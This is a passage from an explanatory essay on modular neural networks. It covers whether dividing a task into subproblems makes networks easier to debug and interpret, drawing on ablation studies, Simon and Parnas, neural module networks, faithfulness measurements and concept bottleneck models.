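# Modular neural networks, debugging and interpretability, and the problem of dividing a task into subproblems

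## What are modular networks and task decompositions?

A modular neural network is an artificial neural network made of distinguishable parts, called modules, that each do part of the work. The idea comes partly from neuroscience, where damage to one region of the brain can take away one ability and spare the rest, and partly from engineering, where a designer can test, repair or replace one component of a machine without taking the others apart. A network with no designed division into modules is called monolithic.

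Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, write that giving modules different subproblems keeps functions separate, which typically makes a network easier to maintain and debug. But they add that meaningful subproblems are hard to find, because the problems people give to neural networks are usually poorly understood. People tend to use a neural network when they cannot write down a procedure for the task, and they would need some of the same missing knowledge to divide the task well. Modular networks also require ordinary engineering decisions about how many modules to use, how large to make them, how to connect them, and what to do when their outputs conflict.

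### How units come to share their work

Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989), in *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, built small network models that had to identify a shape and locate it at the same time. Bullinaria (2001) describes the layout in *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*. The input is a 5 × 5 grid of cells, each on or off, which serves as a crude retina. Each shape is a pattern of five lit cells in a 3 × 3 square, and nine shapes can appear in nine positions, so there are 81 images. The 25 cells feed a middle or "hidden" layer of 18 units, which feeds 18 output units, one for each of the nine shapes ("what") and one for each of the nine positions ("where").

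Each connection has a number called its weight. A hidden unit multiplies each signal it receives by the connection's weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through an S-shaped function to get its activity level. The output units do the same with the activity of the hidden units. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, 450 weights lead into the hidden layer and 324 lead out of it.

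Training sets these weights. They start at random values, so the first outputs are nonsense. The training procedure compares the outputs with the right answers, computes an error E, and works out for each weight w whether a small increase would raise or lower E. It then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

Δw = −η ∂E/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. This method is called gradient descent, and after many passes through the images the outputs are correct. No one specifies at any point what a given hidden unit should represent.

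In the example, the error has two components, one from the "what" outputs and one from the "where" outputs. A hidden unit that feeds both groups therefore gets two corrections on each of its incoming weights, −η ∂E_what/∂w and −η ∂E_where/∂w, which can have opposite signs. In *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, Bullinaria notes that such conflicts can degrade performance, but that a competent learning algorithm should cope with them. He reports that under standard gradient descent, processing tends to spread over all the hidden units, and modules do not emerge spontaneously. This is unsurprising because the error depends only on the outputs, so weights that mix the two tasks have the same error as weights that separate them, provided both give the right answers.

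Large networks show the same mixing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single unit that becomes active for the name of a city in one text, a date in another and a fragment of computer code in a third. Researchers call such units polysemantic and disagree about the cause. One account, which goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), is that a network can represent more features than it has units by letting the features overlap, and that the resulting errors are tolerable when any one input involves only a few features. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a rival account, based on a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues, that random starting weights can produce polysemantic units even when there are more units than features. If the second account holds for real networks, adding units will not be enough to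 make each unit represent a single feature.

### Parts by wiring and parts by function

A module is a part of a network, or of a system of several networks, that a person can identify and study or replace separately. Its interface is whatever it passes to other modules. Modularity can be structural or functional. A network has structural modularity if connections are dense or strong within each part and few or weak between parts. It has functional modularity if each part carries out an identifiable share of the task. The evidence for functional modularity is what stops working when a part is removed.

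Ablation means removing part of a network to see what stops working. In a simple example from *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), if one unit in an image classifier robustly and uniquely detects dogs, switching it off should make the classifier worse at recognizing dogs. This tests cause and effect, unlike a correlation between the unit's activity and pictures of dogs. The result can still mislead, because the effect of switching off one unit varies with the context and with which other units are off. A more demanding test is double dissociation, in which removing part A impairs function A but not B, and removing part B impairs function B but not A. Bullinaria cautions that weak double dissociations can appear even in fully distributed networks when two tasks depend to different degrees on the same resource, though strong ones do seem to require some form of modularity.

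Rueckl and colleagues built some networks with the hidden units split into two groups, one connected only to the "what" outputs and the other only to the "where" outputs. The split improved performance only under some circumstances. With 18 hidden units, it halves the connections to the output layer from 324 to 162, however the units are divided, because each hidden unit feeds nine outputs instead of 18. Since neither group connects to the other task's outputs, the wiring alone determines which task each group serves, and damage to one group cannot affect the other task's outputs.

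Once signals can cross between the parts, wiring is a much poorer guide. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two densely connected sub-networks of 100 units each. Each sub-network received its own handwritten digit, and the whole had to output one digit or the other depending on whether both were odd or both even, or one of each. To solve this, the two sides need to exchange a single bit, odd or even, which is about as narrow as an interface can get. The experimenters varied p, the fraction of possible cross-connections that the network actually had, and measured structural modularity with a standard quantity, Q: the share of connections that fall inside the parts, minus the share one would expect if the connections fell at random. For this network

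Q = ½ (1 − p)/(1 + p),

which runs from 0, when everything connects to everything, to ½, when nothing crosses.

They then measured in three ways how far each side specialized in its own digit. At Q = 0.35, with about 18 per cent of the possible cross-connections present, there was little or no specialization. On two of the three measures, specialization began to rise only above Q = 0.49, when fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction were present. This is one toy task, and the thresholds will surely differ elsewhere, but it shows that we cannot infer a division of labour directly from a modular wiring diagram.

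Amer and Maul hold that structural modularity is necessary but not sufficient for functional modularity. These results fit the claim that it is not sufficient, but the claim that it is necessary now looks too strong, because a functional part can be a direction in the joint activity of the units rather than a set of units. Suppose two units have activities a + b and a − b, where a carries the shape and b the position. Switching off either unit damages both signals. But half the sum of the two activities is a, and setting that combination to zero removes the shape signal while leaving the units at b and −b, with the position signal intact.

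In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) found this arrangement in networks they had trained on 11 cognitive tasks. In one type of network, they tried to impair each of two unrelated tasks separately: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Removing sets of units scored 0.00 on their index of double dissociation, because the collateral damage outweighed the selective damage. Removing suitably chosen combinations of activity scored 0.47.

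### Dividing the task

A task decomposition is a division of a task into subproblems, together with a way to combine their solutions. It is easy to confuse with a division of the network. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023) distinguishes data modularity (groups within the dataset), task modularity (sub-tasks within the goal) and model modularity (identifiable parts within the architecture). In the running example, one could sort the 81 images into nine groups by position, split the goal into "what" and "where", or split the hidden units into two blocks. These divisions need not match. For example, the two blocks of hidden units might process the left and right halves of the retina rather than "what" and "where".

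Sub-tasks can run in parallel, as "what" and "where" do, or in sequence, as when a system that reads street signs first finds the text in a photograph and then recognizes the characters. Sun and Guyon call a task with objective function F decomposable if there are functions f₁, f₂, … whose composition is F. This definition is permissive because it does not require any of the functions to mean anything to a person.

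A decomposition is explicit if a person or a separate procedure specifies it before the modules are trained, and implicit if it arises inside the network during training on the whole task. It is manual if a person came up with it and learned if an algorithm did. These two distinctions are separate, since an algorithm can produce an explicit decomposition, but the literature sometimes blurs them. *Task Decomposition Based on Class Relations*, for instance, uses "explicit" only for divisions that need prior knowledge of the problem, and lists separately those that follow from the class labels in the training data. Both kinds are explicit by the definition above.

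Manual and explicit divisions are the familiar kind. *Modular Neural Computer* (2026) starts from a known algorithm and assigns each operation to its own module, with the same interface for all modules, so training does not have to discover the division. Dividing a task by its class labels takes less work. To tell the nine shapes apart, a designer can set up nine subproblems of the form "this shape or any other", or 36 of the form "this shape or that one".

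A learned division can be just as explicit. *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (2023) describes a method that sorts documents into clusters of balanced size according to the words they contain, then trains a separate language model on each cluster. An algorithm chooses the clusters, but the full list of which document belongs to which cluster exists before any model is trained, and anyone can read it.

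Learned and implicit divisions leave no such list. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) describes functional parts that arise when networks with no designed modules are trained under a pressure that favours sparsity. In the system that Jacobs and Jordan describe in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, people fix the number of sub-networks, but competition for training examples determines which sub-network does what. The structure is therefore manual, while the division of the task is implicit. The remaining combination, a division that is itself both manual and implicit, is empty because a person who divides a task specifies the division.

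The difference matters for interpreting the network. An investigator can inspect an explicit division before training, although the trained modules may not follow it. The investigator has to find an implicit division, by ablation or some other means, before judging whether it makes sense.

Amer and Maul sort the choices in designing a modular network into four levels. The domain is the data, and topology is the pattern of connections. Formation is the process that builds this pattern, whether by hand, by simulated evolution or by learning. Integration is how the modules' outputs combine into one answer. In their example, a classifier of handwritten digits, the domain consists of the original images plus a filtered copy of each, the topology has two paths, an evolutionary algorithm forms them, and a final round of training integrates their outputs. Every modular network involves a choice at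 the last three levels, but explicitly partitioning the domain is optional. Dividing a task is hardest at the domain level. They hold that a good partition of the domain amounts to a good decomposition of the problem, but for a task such as face recognition, nobody can work out analytically what that partition should be.

### What it takes to read and repair a part

Räuker and colleagues define an interpretability method broadly, as any process that characterizes a system's computations in terms a human can understand. Debugging requires a stricter definition, under which a part is interpretable if a person can state what it does and correctly predict the effect of removing it. A network is debuggable to the extent that a person can also trace an error to a part. The definition of an interpretable part includes prediction because it is easy to come up with plausible explanations of what a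 unit or module does. Räuker and colleagues argue that an interpretation is a hypothesis, which gains support only when its predictions come true and holds only for the kind of data on which it has been tested.

Suppose the small network locates a shape correctly but misidentifies it. In the fully connected version, 612 weights influence the "what" outputs, and 450 of these also influence the "where" outputs, so correcting the identification may disrupt the location. If the hidden units are split evenly, 306 weights influence the "what" outputs and none of them affects "where", so there are half as many weights to search and changing them cannot disrupt the location. But the split doesn't reveal which of the 306 weights is at fault, or why. Amer and Maul acknowledge that processing inside each module is still distributed, and that loose coupling between modules offers a way to localize the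 fault.

Arranging modules in a sequence can narrow the search further, because a person can inspect the output of each stage. Sun and Guyon give the example of a factory that buys raw material, forges it into parts and assembles them. If the product fails because the material was bad, only the purchasing stage needs fixing. This works only if a person can judge the intermediate output, which is possible for a piece of metal but usually not for a list of several hundred activity levels.

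A good test score also doesn't show that someone has divided a trained network correctly. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) points out that most work on splitting trained networks relies on accuracy, and that the extracted parts can match the original's average accuracy while classifying differently near the boundaries between classes. Anyone debugging those parts is then working on a slightly different network from the one that made the error.

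## Why should separate parts make a network easier to debug and read?

The argument for building networks from separate parts comes from Herbert Simon's work on complex systems and from software engineering, where programmers had to divide programs too large for one person to follow. Some steps of the argument apply to neural networks better than others.

### Watches, safes and buildings

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) tells a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both build watches of 1,000 parts, and customers often phone them while they work. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the assembly he is working on.

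Suppose the chance of an interruption is p = 0.01 for each part added. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts without a call, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small, ten larger and the watch itself), but each attempt succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. This is too high by a factor of two, because it charges Hora five parts' work per attempt when most of his attempts succeed and take ten. The expected number of attempted additions before n succeed in a row is

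(1/p) × [(1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1],

which gives about 2.3 million for Tempus and about 1,170 for Hora's 111 assemblies together. The ratio is about 2,000.

The parable shows that stable parts limit how much a disturbance can destroy, but it is about building a system rather than finding faults in one. Simon's example of a safe is closer to debugging. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a blind search of the 100¹⁰ combinations would take about 50 billion billion tries on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, a person can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 500 tries. The dials would be just as separate without the clicks, but the person could not check each one before the safe opened.

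Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room evens out in hours, almost independently of the other rooms, while the whole building takes days. Once each room has an even temperature, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperatures. Let rᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference. The building is nearly decomposable if someone can order the cubicles so that all the large rᵢⱼ lie in square blocks along the diagonal of the table of these rates, and every entry outside the blocks is at most some small number ε.

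In such a system, each part behaves roughly independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate behaviour. An investigator can therefore study one part in detail and summarize the rest. Simon adds that we may be largely unable to understand complex systems without this structure, because following all their interactions would exceed our memory and ability to calculate.

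He also concedes that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of all conceivable ones. He expects to find them in nature because systems that grow out of stable smaller systems have time to evolve. That reason does not easily apply to a neural network trained by gradient descent, which starts with all its units in place and adjusts them together.

### What a module should hide

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, asked how programmers should divide a program into parts. His example is a program that produces every rotation of each line of a text by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, then prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. He divided it in two ways. The conventional division follows the flowchart, with modules for input, rotation, alphabetizing and output, plus one that controls the sequence. These modules share tables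 in memory, so each depends on the tables' exact layout.

In the other division, each module hides a design decision from the rest. One module stores the lines, and other modules get a character by calling a function with the line, word and character numbers. Nothing outside the storage module depends on how it stores the text. Parnas calls this criterion information hiding.

Parnas then went through some likely changes. Changing the input format affects one module in either version. But if a programmer stops packing characters four to a memory word, every module in the flowchart version has to change, and only one in the other version. Storing the rotations in full, instead of keeping an index to them, affects three modules in the flowchart version and one in the other. The flowchart version is also harder to read, because its output module makes sense only to someone who knows something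 about the input, rotation and alphabetizing modules. Parnas thought the second version avoided this problem, but he called that a subjective judgement.

Both versions consist of small parts with well-defined interfaces, so the benefit depends not just on having modules but on how much each one relies on the inner workings of the others. Parnas also notes that the two versions could be identical once assembled into a running program, because the separation that helps people may exist only in the text they read and edit. A trained network usually has no such text, so its separation has to exist in the weights and activity, or in a description that someone works out afterwards.

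Parnas quotes a 1970 textbook's claim that programmers can trace errors to specific modules and so search less code when debugging. His own comparison covers ease of change, independent development and comprehensibility, but not error tracing.

### Two worked examples

In a network of 400 units where any two might interact, there are 400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800 pairs to consider. If the units form four blocks of 100 that don't interact with each other, there are 4 × (100 × 99 / 2) = 19,800 pairs, about a quarter as many. The reduction is larger when units act in threes, from about 10.6 million possible triples to about 650,000, a sixteenth as many. Someone who needs to read only one block still has 4,950 pairs to consider, down from 79,800.

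The second example concerns finding a fault. Suppose a system has three stages in sequence, each stage handles its input correctly 95% of the time, the stages fail independently, and the final result is right only if all three stages are right. The probability of a correct result is

0.95³ ≈ 0.857,

so the system fails 14.3% of the time. The probability that exactly one stage is wrong is 3 × 0.05 × 0.95² ≈ 0.135. Exactly one stage is therefore at fault in 0.135/0.143, or about 95%, of failures. To find it, a person checks the output of the first stage, and if that is right, the output of the second. If both are right, the third stage is at fault. When two or three stages are wrong, the same procedure finds the earliest one, and the person can repair it and check again.

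Even a long chain of stages needs few checks. With 16 stages, a person can check the output of the eighth, then search the first half if it is wrong and the second half if it is right. Four such checks are enough to find a stage that received a correct input and produced a wrong output.

It matters whether the stages' errors are independent. If half of each stage's errors fall on difficult inputs that all three stages get wrong, only about 73% of failures have exactly one faulty stage, and repairing the first faulty stage will often leave the result wrong.

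### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that each module has one function, that little information passes between modules, that a person can tell whether an intermediate output is correct, and that one module can be repaired without affecting the others.

Counting pairs does not show that a module has one function. Each of the four blocks could do part of every task, and a reader would then have four smaller blocks to work out, none of which could be labelled with a single task. Weak links between modules do not guarantee that they divide the work, as Béna and Goodman's sub-networks show.

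The assumption that little passes between modules covers what each module relies on as well as the number of connections. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) describes two plug-ins for blogging software. One replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a weather report, and the other turns ":]" into a smiley. Each works on its own, but if the smiley plug-in runs first on a post with a weather tag, it converts the last two characters of the tag, and the post shows "[:weather" followed by a smiley. Each plug-in did what its designer intended, so checking them separately would not reveal a faulty one. The three-stage example ruled out this case by assuming that a wrong result always means a wrong stage.

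A person needs a standard to judge whether an intermediate output is correct. Kästner and colleagues illustrate this with a tax program that computes income, then deductions, then the text of the return. If the deductions are wrong only because the program computed the income wrongly, the income component is at fault, since the deductions component handled its input correctly. A person can check each component against the tax rules, but no comparable rules exist for a captioning system whose middle stage proposes 500 sentences that might describe a photograph. In experiments on such systems, blame has been much harder to assign.

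The three-stage example fails if nobody can judge the intermediate outputs. The stages are still separate, and exactly one is at fault in about 95% of failures. But someone who knows only that the final result is wrong must assign each stage the same probability of being at fault, 0.05/0.143, or about 35%, and will usually pick a working stage to repair. If exactly one stage is wrong and the person judges each intermediate output correctly 80% of the time, the procedure finds the faulty stage with probability 0.8 if it is the first and 0.8² = 0.64 if it is the second or third, which averages to 69%. At 50% accuracy the average is one in three, the same as guessing.

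The remaining assumption, that a repair stays local, holds for the tax program. Correcting one component may expose a later bug that the first one had hidden, but it adds no new bug. Correcting a learned component can introduce new errors elsewhere in the network, because the other components may have adapted to its mistakes.

### Three separate benefits

People who recommend modular networks often treat three benefits as one: locating an error, understanding a computation, and changing one behaviour without disturbing others. Amer and Maul, for example, write that when modules correspond to different functions, "error localization and fixing tend to be easier", but a system can help with one of these and not the other.

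Locating an error requires outputs that someone can check, or spare parts to swap in. A mechanic can find a dead component by replacing components one at a time, without knowing how any of them works. Understanding a computation also requires a readable account of what happens inside the part, and knowing where the fault is does not provide one. Even a system that someone understands can be hard to change. A programmer who had learned Parnas's flowchart version thoroughly would still have to edit every module to store the characters differently.

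Changing one behaviour safely requires a boundary that contains the effects of the change, but very little understanding of the network. The split "what" and "where" network has such a boundary, so an engineer could retrain one half without knowing what any hidden unit represents. An experiment that demonstrates one of these benefits therefore does not establish the other two.

Separate parts help the people who debug and read a network. Kästner and colleagues point out that programmers divide large systems because human memory and attention are limited, while learning algorithms can fit millions of parameters at once. In machine learning, division is optional, and engineers use it mainly to build in what they know about a problem or to reuse existing models. In one captioning competition, for example, some entrants used several models and others trained just one.

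### "Changing anything changes everything"

Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) make the standard objection in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Drawing on experience with live systems at Google, they argue that machine learning mixes signals together, making it impossible to improve one in isolation. They call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the distribution of one input changes, retraining can change the weights on all the others. Adding or removing an input can do the same, as can changing the learning settings or how the data is selected.

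Entanglement also occurs between separate models. Suppose one model estimates temperatures two degrees too high, and a second model learns to predict electricity demand from those estimates. The second model will fit the biased values, so if an engineer then corrects the bias, the demand forecasts get worse. Sculley and colleagues describe chains of models in which each learns a correction to the one before. Such a chain can reach a deadlock where improving any single model harms the whole system.

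Combining models by vote can have a similar effect. Imagine ten test cases and three models that decide by majority. Model A is wrong on cases 1 and 2, model B on cases 3 and 4, and model C on cases 5 and 6, so the majority is right on all ten. An engineer then retrains A so that it is wrong only on case 3. A gets nine cases right instead of eight, but A and B are now both wrong on case 3, so the system drops from ten correct answers to nine.

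One reply is that systems in which one model learns to correct another's errors are badly separated, because the correcting model depends on the kind of internal detail that Parnas wanted modules to hide. Several of the remedies that Sculley and colleagues suggest are forms of separation: isolating models, restricting access to their outputs, and freezing a version of a signal until engineers have tested its replacement. Kästner and colleagues also recommend limiting interactions to a few controlled points. In a self-driving car, for instance, the cruise control, the emergency brake and the map may each propose a speed, and a simple rule can select the lowest.

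Modi, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modular Machine Learning Pipelines*, support this reply. They observe that dividing a problem among several models implies a division of labour that ordinary training does not enforce, so the models can become coupled as they learn. They designed training penalties that eliminate this coupling, and the resulting components can be trained independently. Coupling is therefore not inevitable in a system with more than one learned part, although dividing the system into parts does not by itself prevent it.

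The reply has limits. Sculley and colleagues recommend isolation where the subproblems "decompose naturally", but those of a poorly understood task may not. Frozen signals become outdated, and maintaining several versions costs money. The reply also becomes circular if engineers call a system well separated only after its repairs have stayed local. To test whether separation keeps repairs local, they have to measure the separation first, for example by ablation, and then make a repair and see what else changes.

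## Do parts designed by people do what their labels say?

The most direct way to get readable parts is for a person to divide a task into jobs, build a part for each job and name the part after it. Whether the trained parts do those jobs depends on what the training procedure checks.

### One module per class

The simplest way to divide a task by hand is by class label, as with the nine shapes. For the ten handwritten digits, a scheme called one-against-all uses ten modules, each of which separates one digit from all the others. One-against-one uses 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 modules, one for each pair of digits. Amer and Maul also describe a compromise called P-against-Q, where each module separates one group of classes from another.

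A designer can do this without any insight into the task, such as how people tell a 4 from a 9, because the list of classes comes with the training data. Each module still gets an easier problem than the whole. With 1,000 examples of each digit, a one-against-one module trains on 2,000 images instead of 10,000. The labels are also reliable in a limited sense. Training compares the output of the "4 or 9" module with the correct answer to that question, so an engineer can measure how often the module is right.

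Such modules also help engineers locate errors. Suppose the 45 modules vote on an image of a 4. Nine of them compare 4 with another digit. If all nine are right, 4 gets nine votes and every other digit gets at most eight, because each has lost to 4. The other 36 modules choose between two wrong digits, and their votes cannot change the result. So if the system gives the wrong answer, at least one of the nine is wrong, and an engineer who knows that the image shows a 4 can see which.

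But the scheme only divides up the answers. The "4 or 9" module is a small monolithic network, and you can't tell from its label whether it responds to the gap at the top of a 4 or to something irrelevant. The same is true when researchers cut a trained network into one module per class. Amer and Maul note that the approach assumes the classes are a good way to divide the problem. For a task like answering questions about photographs, the possible answers are a poor guide to the steps involved.

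### A network assembled for each question

In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) divided the steps instead. A neural module network has a library of small modules and connects them differently for each question. For example, a standard grammar parser reduces the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?" to a nested expression, roughly is(red, above(circle)), and fixed rules turn this expression into a layout of modules.

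Two "attend" modules each take the image and produce a heat map, a grid of numbers that should be high over red shapes in one map and over circles in the other. A "re-attend" module for the word "above" shifts the circle map upward. A "combine" module keeps the places where both maps are high, and a "measure" module outputs yes if anything is left and no otherwise. Later systems call the "attend" module "find" and add others such as "compare", which takes two maps. The parser and the rules determine which modules handle a question, whereas in some other systems a gate has to learn this.

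The training data consist of images, questions and answers, and don't mark where the circles are for the "circle" module. Gradient descent adjusts all the modules in a layout together to produce the right answer. Andreas and colleagues write that the module names are "a notational convenience", and that the "cat" module does not start out as a cat recognizer and could in principle become a couch recognizer. They expect it to specialize in cats because it uses the same weights for every question that mentions a cat, so its output has to be useful in many layouts.

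On a set of 244 questions about simple arrangements of coloured shapes, the modular network got 90.6% right, compared with 65.3% for a network without modules and 63.0% for always giving the most common answer. When trained without any of the questions that need six modules, the modular network still got 89.7% of those questions right. The modules therefore kept working in larger layouts than any in training, which suggests that each does a fairly stable job. The evidence that each module did the job its name describes was weaker, since it came from looking at example heat maps.

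The modules alone correctly answered 42.7% of questions about photographs. The full system reached 54.8% by adding a second network that reads only the question and can guess that a bear is brown without using the image. A correct answer from the full system may therefore depend little on the modules. The parser can also divide the question wrongly. It reduced "are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" to be(people, likely), and no set of working modules could answer the original question from that.

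### Do modules help people understand the network?

*Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) tested on people whether a modular network is more interpretable, which researchers had often claimed without such a test. The network's designers chose the kinds of module, but a controller learned which to use at each step. During training, the network runs every module at every step and averages their outputs using learned weights. By the end of training, nearly all the weight at each step is on a single module.

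They trained one version to copy layouts supplied by experts and trained another using only the answers. They compared both with MAC, a network that also works in steps and highlights words and image regions at each one, but has no separate modules. All three answered questions about computer-generated images of simple objects.

Human evaluators looked at the highlighted words and regions along with the final answer, and rated from 1 to 4 how clearly they could follow the steps. Then, with the final answer hidden, they judged whether the network had got the question right. Half of the answers were right, so guessing would score 50%.

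| Network | Accuracy | Clarity of steps (1–4) | Correct judgements of success or failure (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modular, expert layouts | 96.5% | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 |
| Modular, learned layouts | 93.0% | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 |
| MAC, no modules | 98.9% | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 |

Modules made the steps look much clearer, but the evidence that they helped people predict failures is weak. Only the version with learned layouts beat guessing by more than the margin of error. Its six-point lead over MAC could easily be chance, because the margin of error on that difference is about ten points. Hu and colleagues conclude that their network is more interpretable on both measures, but the results on the second, predicting failures, don't support that.

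The version that people found clearest also had the lowest score for predicting failures, though again the differences are small. Hu and colleagues suspect that this network learned to produce intuitive layouts because its training rewarded them, but solves the problem some other way. Checking a suspicion like this requires comparing each module's output with its name.

### Comparing each module's output with its name

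Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*. In one task, the network sees two photographs and must decide whether a sentence about them is true. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the layout finds the dogs and counts them, filters for the black ones and counts those, then checks whether the two counts are equal.

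An object detector first draws boxes around things in the photographs, and each module then assigns a probability to every box. The "find dogs" module should give high probabilities to the boxes around dogs and low ones to the rest. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module ought to select. The experimenters treated any box with a probability above 0.5 as selected, and counted it as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with one of the experts' boxes. Precision is the share of selected boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the experts' boxes that the module found. The score for faithfulness, F1, combines the two:

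F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The experimenters supplied the correct layout for every sentence, so parsing mistakes could not lower the score. Even perfect modules would average only 0.89, because the detector sometimes produces no suitable box.

| Network | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monolithic | 71.7% | none |
| Modular, flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
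| Modular, counter that adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Modular, counter that also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with words isolated | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with "find" and "filter" trained beforehand | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

With the flexible counter, the modular network was almost as accurate as the monolithic one, but its modules scored only 0.11. In one example, the modular network correctly judged "All the dogs are black" to be false, although its "find dogs" module had missed one of the dogs.

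Much of the trouble came from the "count" module. The flexible counter receives the boxes' visual features as well as their probabilities, so it can learn to do the finding and filtering itself. The simplest counter adds up the probabilities and has nothing to learn, so its total is right only if the earlier modules assign sensible probabilities. But it can count an object that isn't there, because twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one. A third counter, with fewer than 300 adjustable numbers, learns to ignore low probabilities and overlapping boxes. The remedy is to give a module access to less information, an idea Parnas would recognize.

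Modern language encoders caused a similar problem because they mix information from neighbouring words, so the representation of "car" in "red car" can include the colour. The "find car" module may then find only red cars, leaving the "filter red" module nothing to remove. The experimenters prevented this by blanking out the words that a module was not supposed to use. They also trained "find" and "filter" beforehand on another dataset, where people had marked the correct boxes.

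Together, these changes raised the score to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points compared with the flexible counter. The improvement is large, but the score is still only about half of what the detector's boxes allow. Modules did much better on common objects. The "find" module averaged 0.71 for dogs and 0.05 for safety pins.

Subramanian and colleagues ran similar tests on questions about written passages, using a different measure in which lower scores mean more faithful modules. Giving some of the modules their own target outputs during training improved the score from 11.2 to 6.5, and the network answered slightly better than before. In another comparison, removing a module that could answer a question directly from the passage, without any visible steps, improved the score from 9.5 to 6.9 but made the answers worse.

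Module names can also be wrong when a network has too few modules. To find the longest touchdown in a report of an American football game, one module should find all the touchdowns and another should pick the longest. Without the second module, the "find touchdown" module has to pick the longest one too. Leaving out the modules that sort and compare worsened the score from 6.5 to 8.4.

Faithful modules did not always generalize better. On the photographs, the least faithful network tended to generalize best to new kinds of layout. On the passages, the experimenters trained a network on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested it on questions about minimums and "less than". Training the modules' outputs directly raised its score on the test questions from 32.3 to 78.3 out of 100.

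The low scores are unsurprising because training on the final answer changes the weights only to make that answer right. A "find" module that misses half the dogs adds no error if the counter makes up for it, so this training does not enforce what the designer intended by the label. This makes the usual method of tracing a fault, checking each stage in order, less reliable. Someone using it will often stop at "find" because its output is wrong, but "find" also gives wrong outputs when the final answer is right, so a wrong output is little evidence that it caused the failure.

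### Concept bottleneck models

An obvious remedy is to train the intermediate values on their own labels. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues did this in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) with two networks in sequence. The first, g, takes an image x and predicts a list of named concepts c, such as whether a knee X-ray shows bone spurs. The second, f, computes the final answer y, such as the severity of arthritis, from these predictions alone, so the whole system computes f(g(x)). People choose the concepts and label them in the training data.

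There are three ways to train the pair. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts, so it never sees g's predictions until the system is in use. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions. In joint training, both learn together by reducing

(error in y) + λ × (total error in the concepts),

where λ sets how much the concepts matter compared with the final answer. At λ = 0 the system is an ordinary network whose intermediate values have names but no training to match them.

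Koh and colleagues tested the method on 36,369 data points from knee X-rays, with ten concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays. On the birds, the jointly trained system misidentified the species in 19.9% of photographs and the independently trained system in 24.0%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Predictions of individual bird concepts were wrong only about 3% of the time.

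The bottleneck also lets people correct the network's mistakes. A radiologist who sees that the network has wrongly reported a bone spur can change that value and let f recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by substituting the recorded values. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale of arthritis severity from 0 to 3. But in a jointly trained X-ray system with λ = 0.01, replacing all the predicted concepts with the true ones made the answers slightly worse. The second network evidently relied on something in the predicted values besides the concepts.

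### How information leaks through a concept

Researchers call this extra information concept leakage. A made-up case shows how it works. Suppose a system has to tell two species of bird apart, A and B, and its only concept is "red wings", which is true of half the birds in each species. The concept is useless for the task. But suppose the first network outputs these values:

| | Species A | Species B |
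| --- | --- | --- |
| Red wings | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Other wings | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If we round each value to 0 or 1, it always labels the concept correctly. But the second network can also tell the species from the exact value, so its accuracy is 100%. If a person tries to correct the values by setting them to exactly 0 or 1, that information is lost and accuracy falls to 50%.

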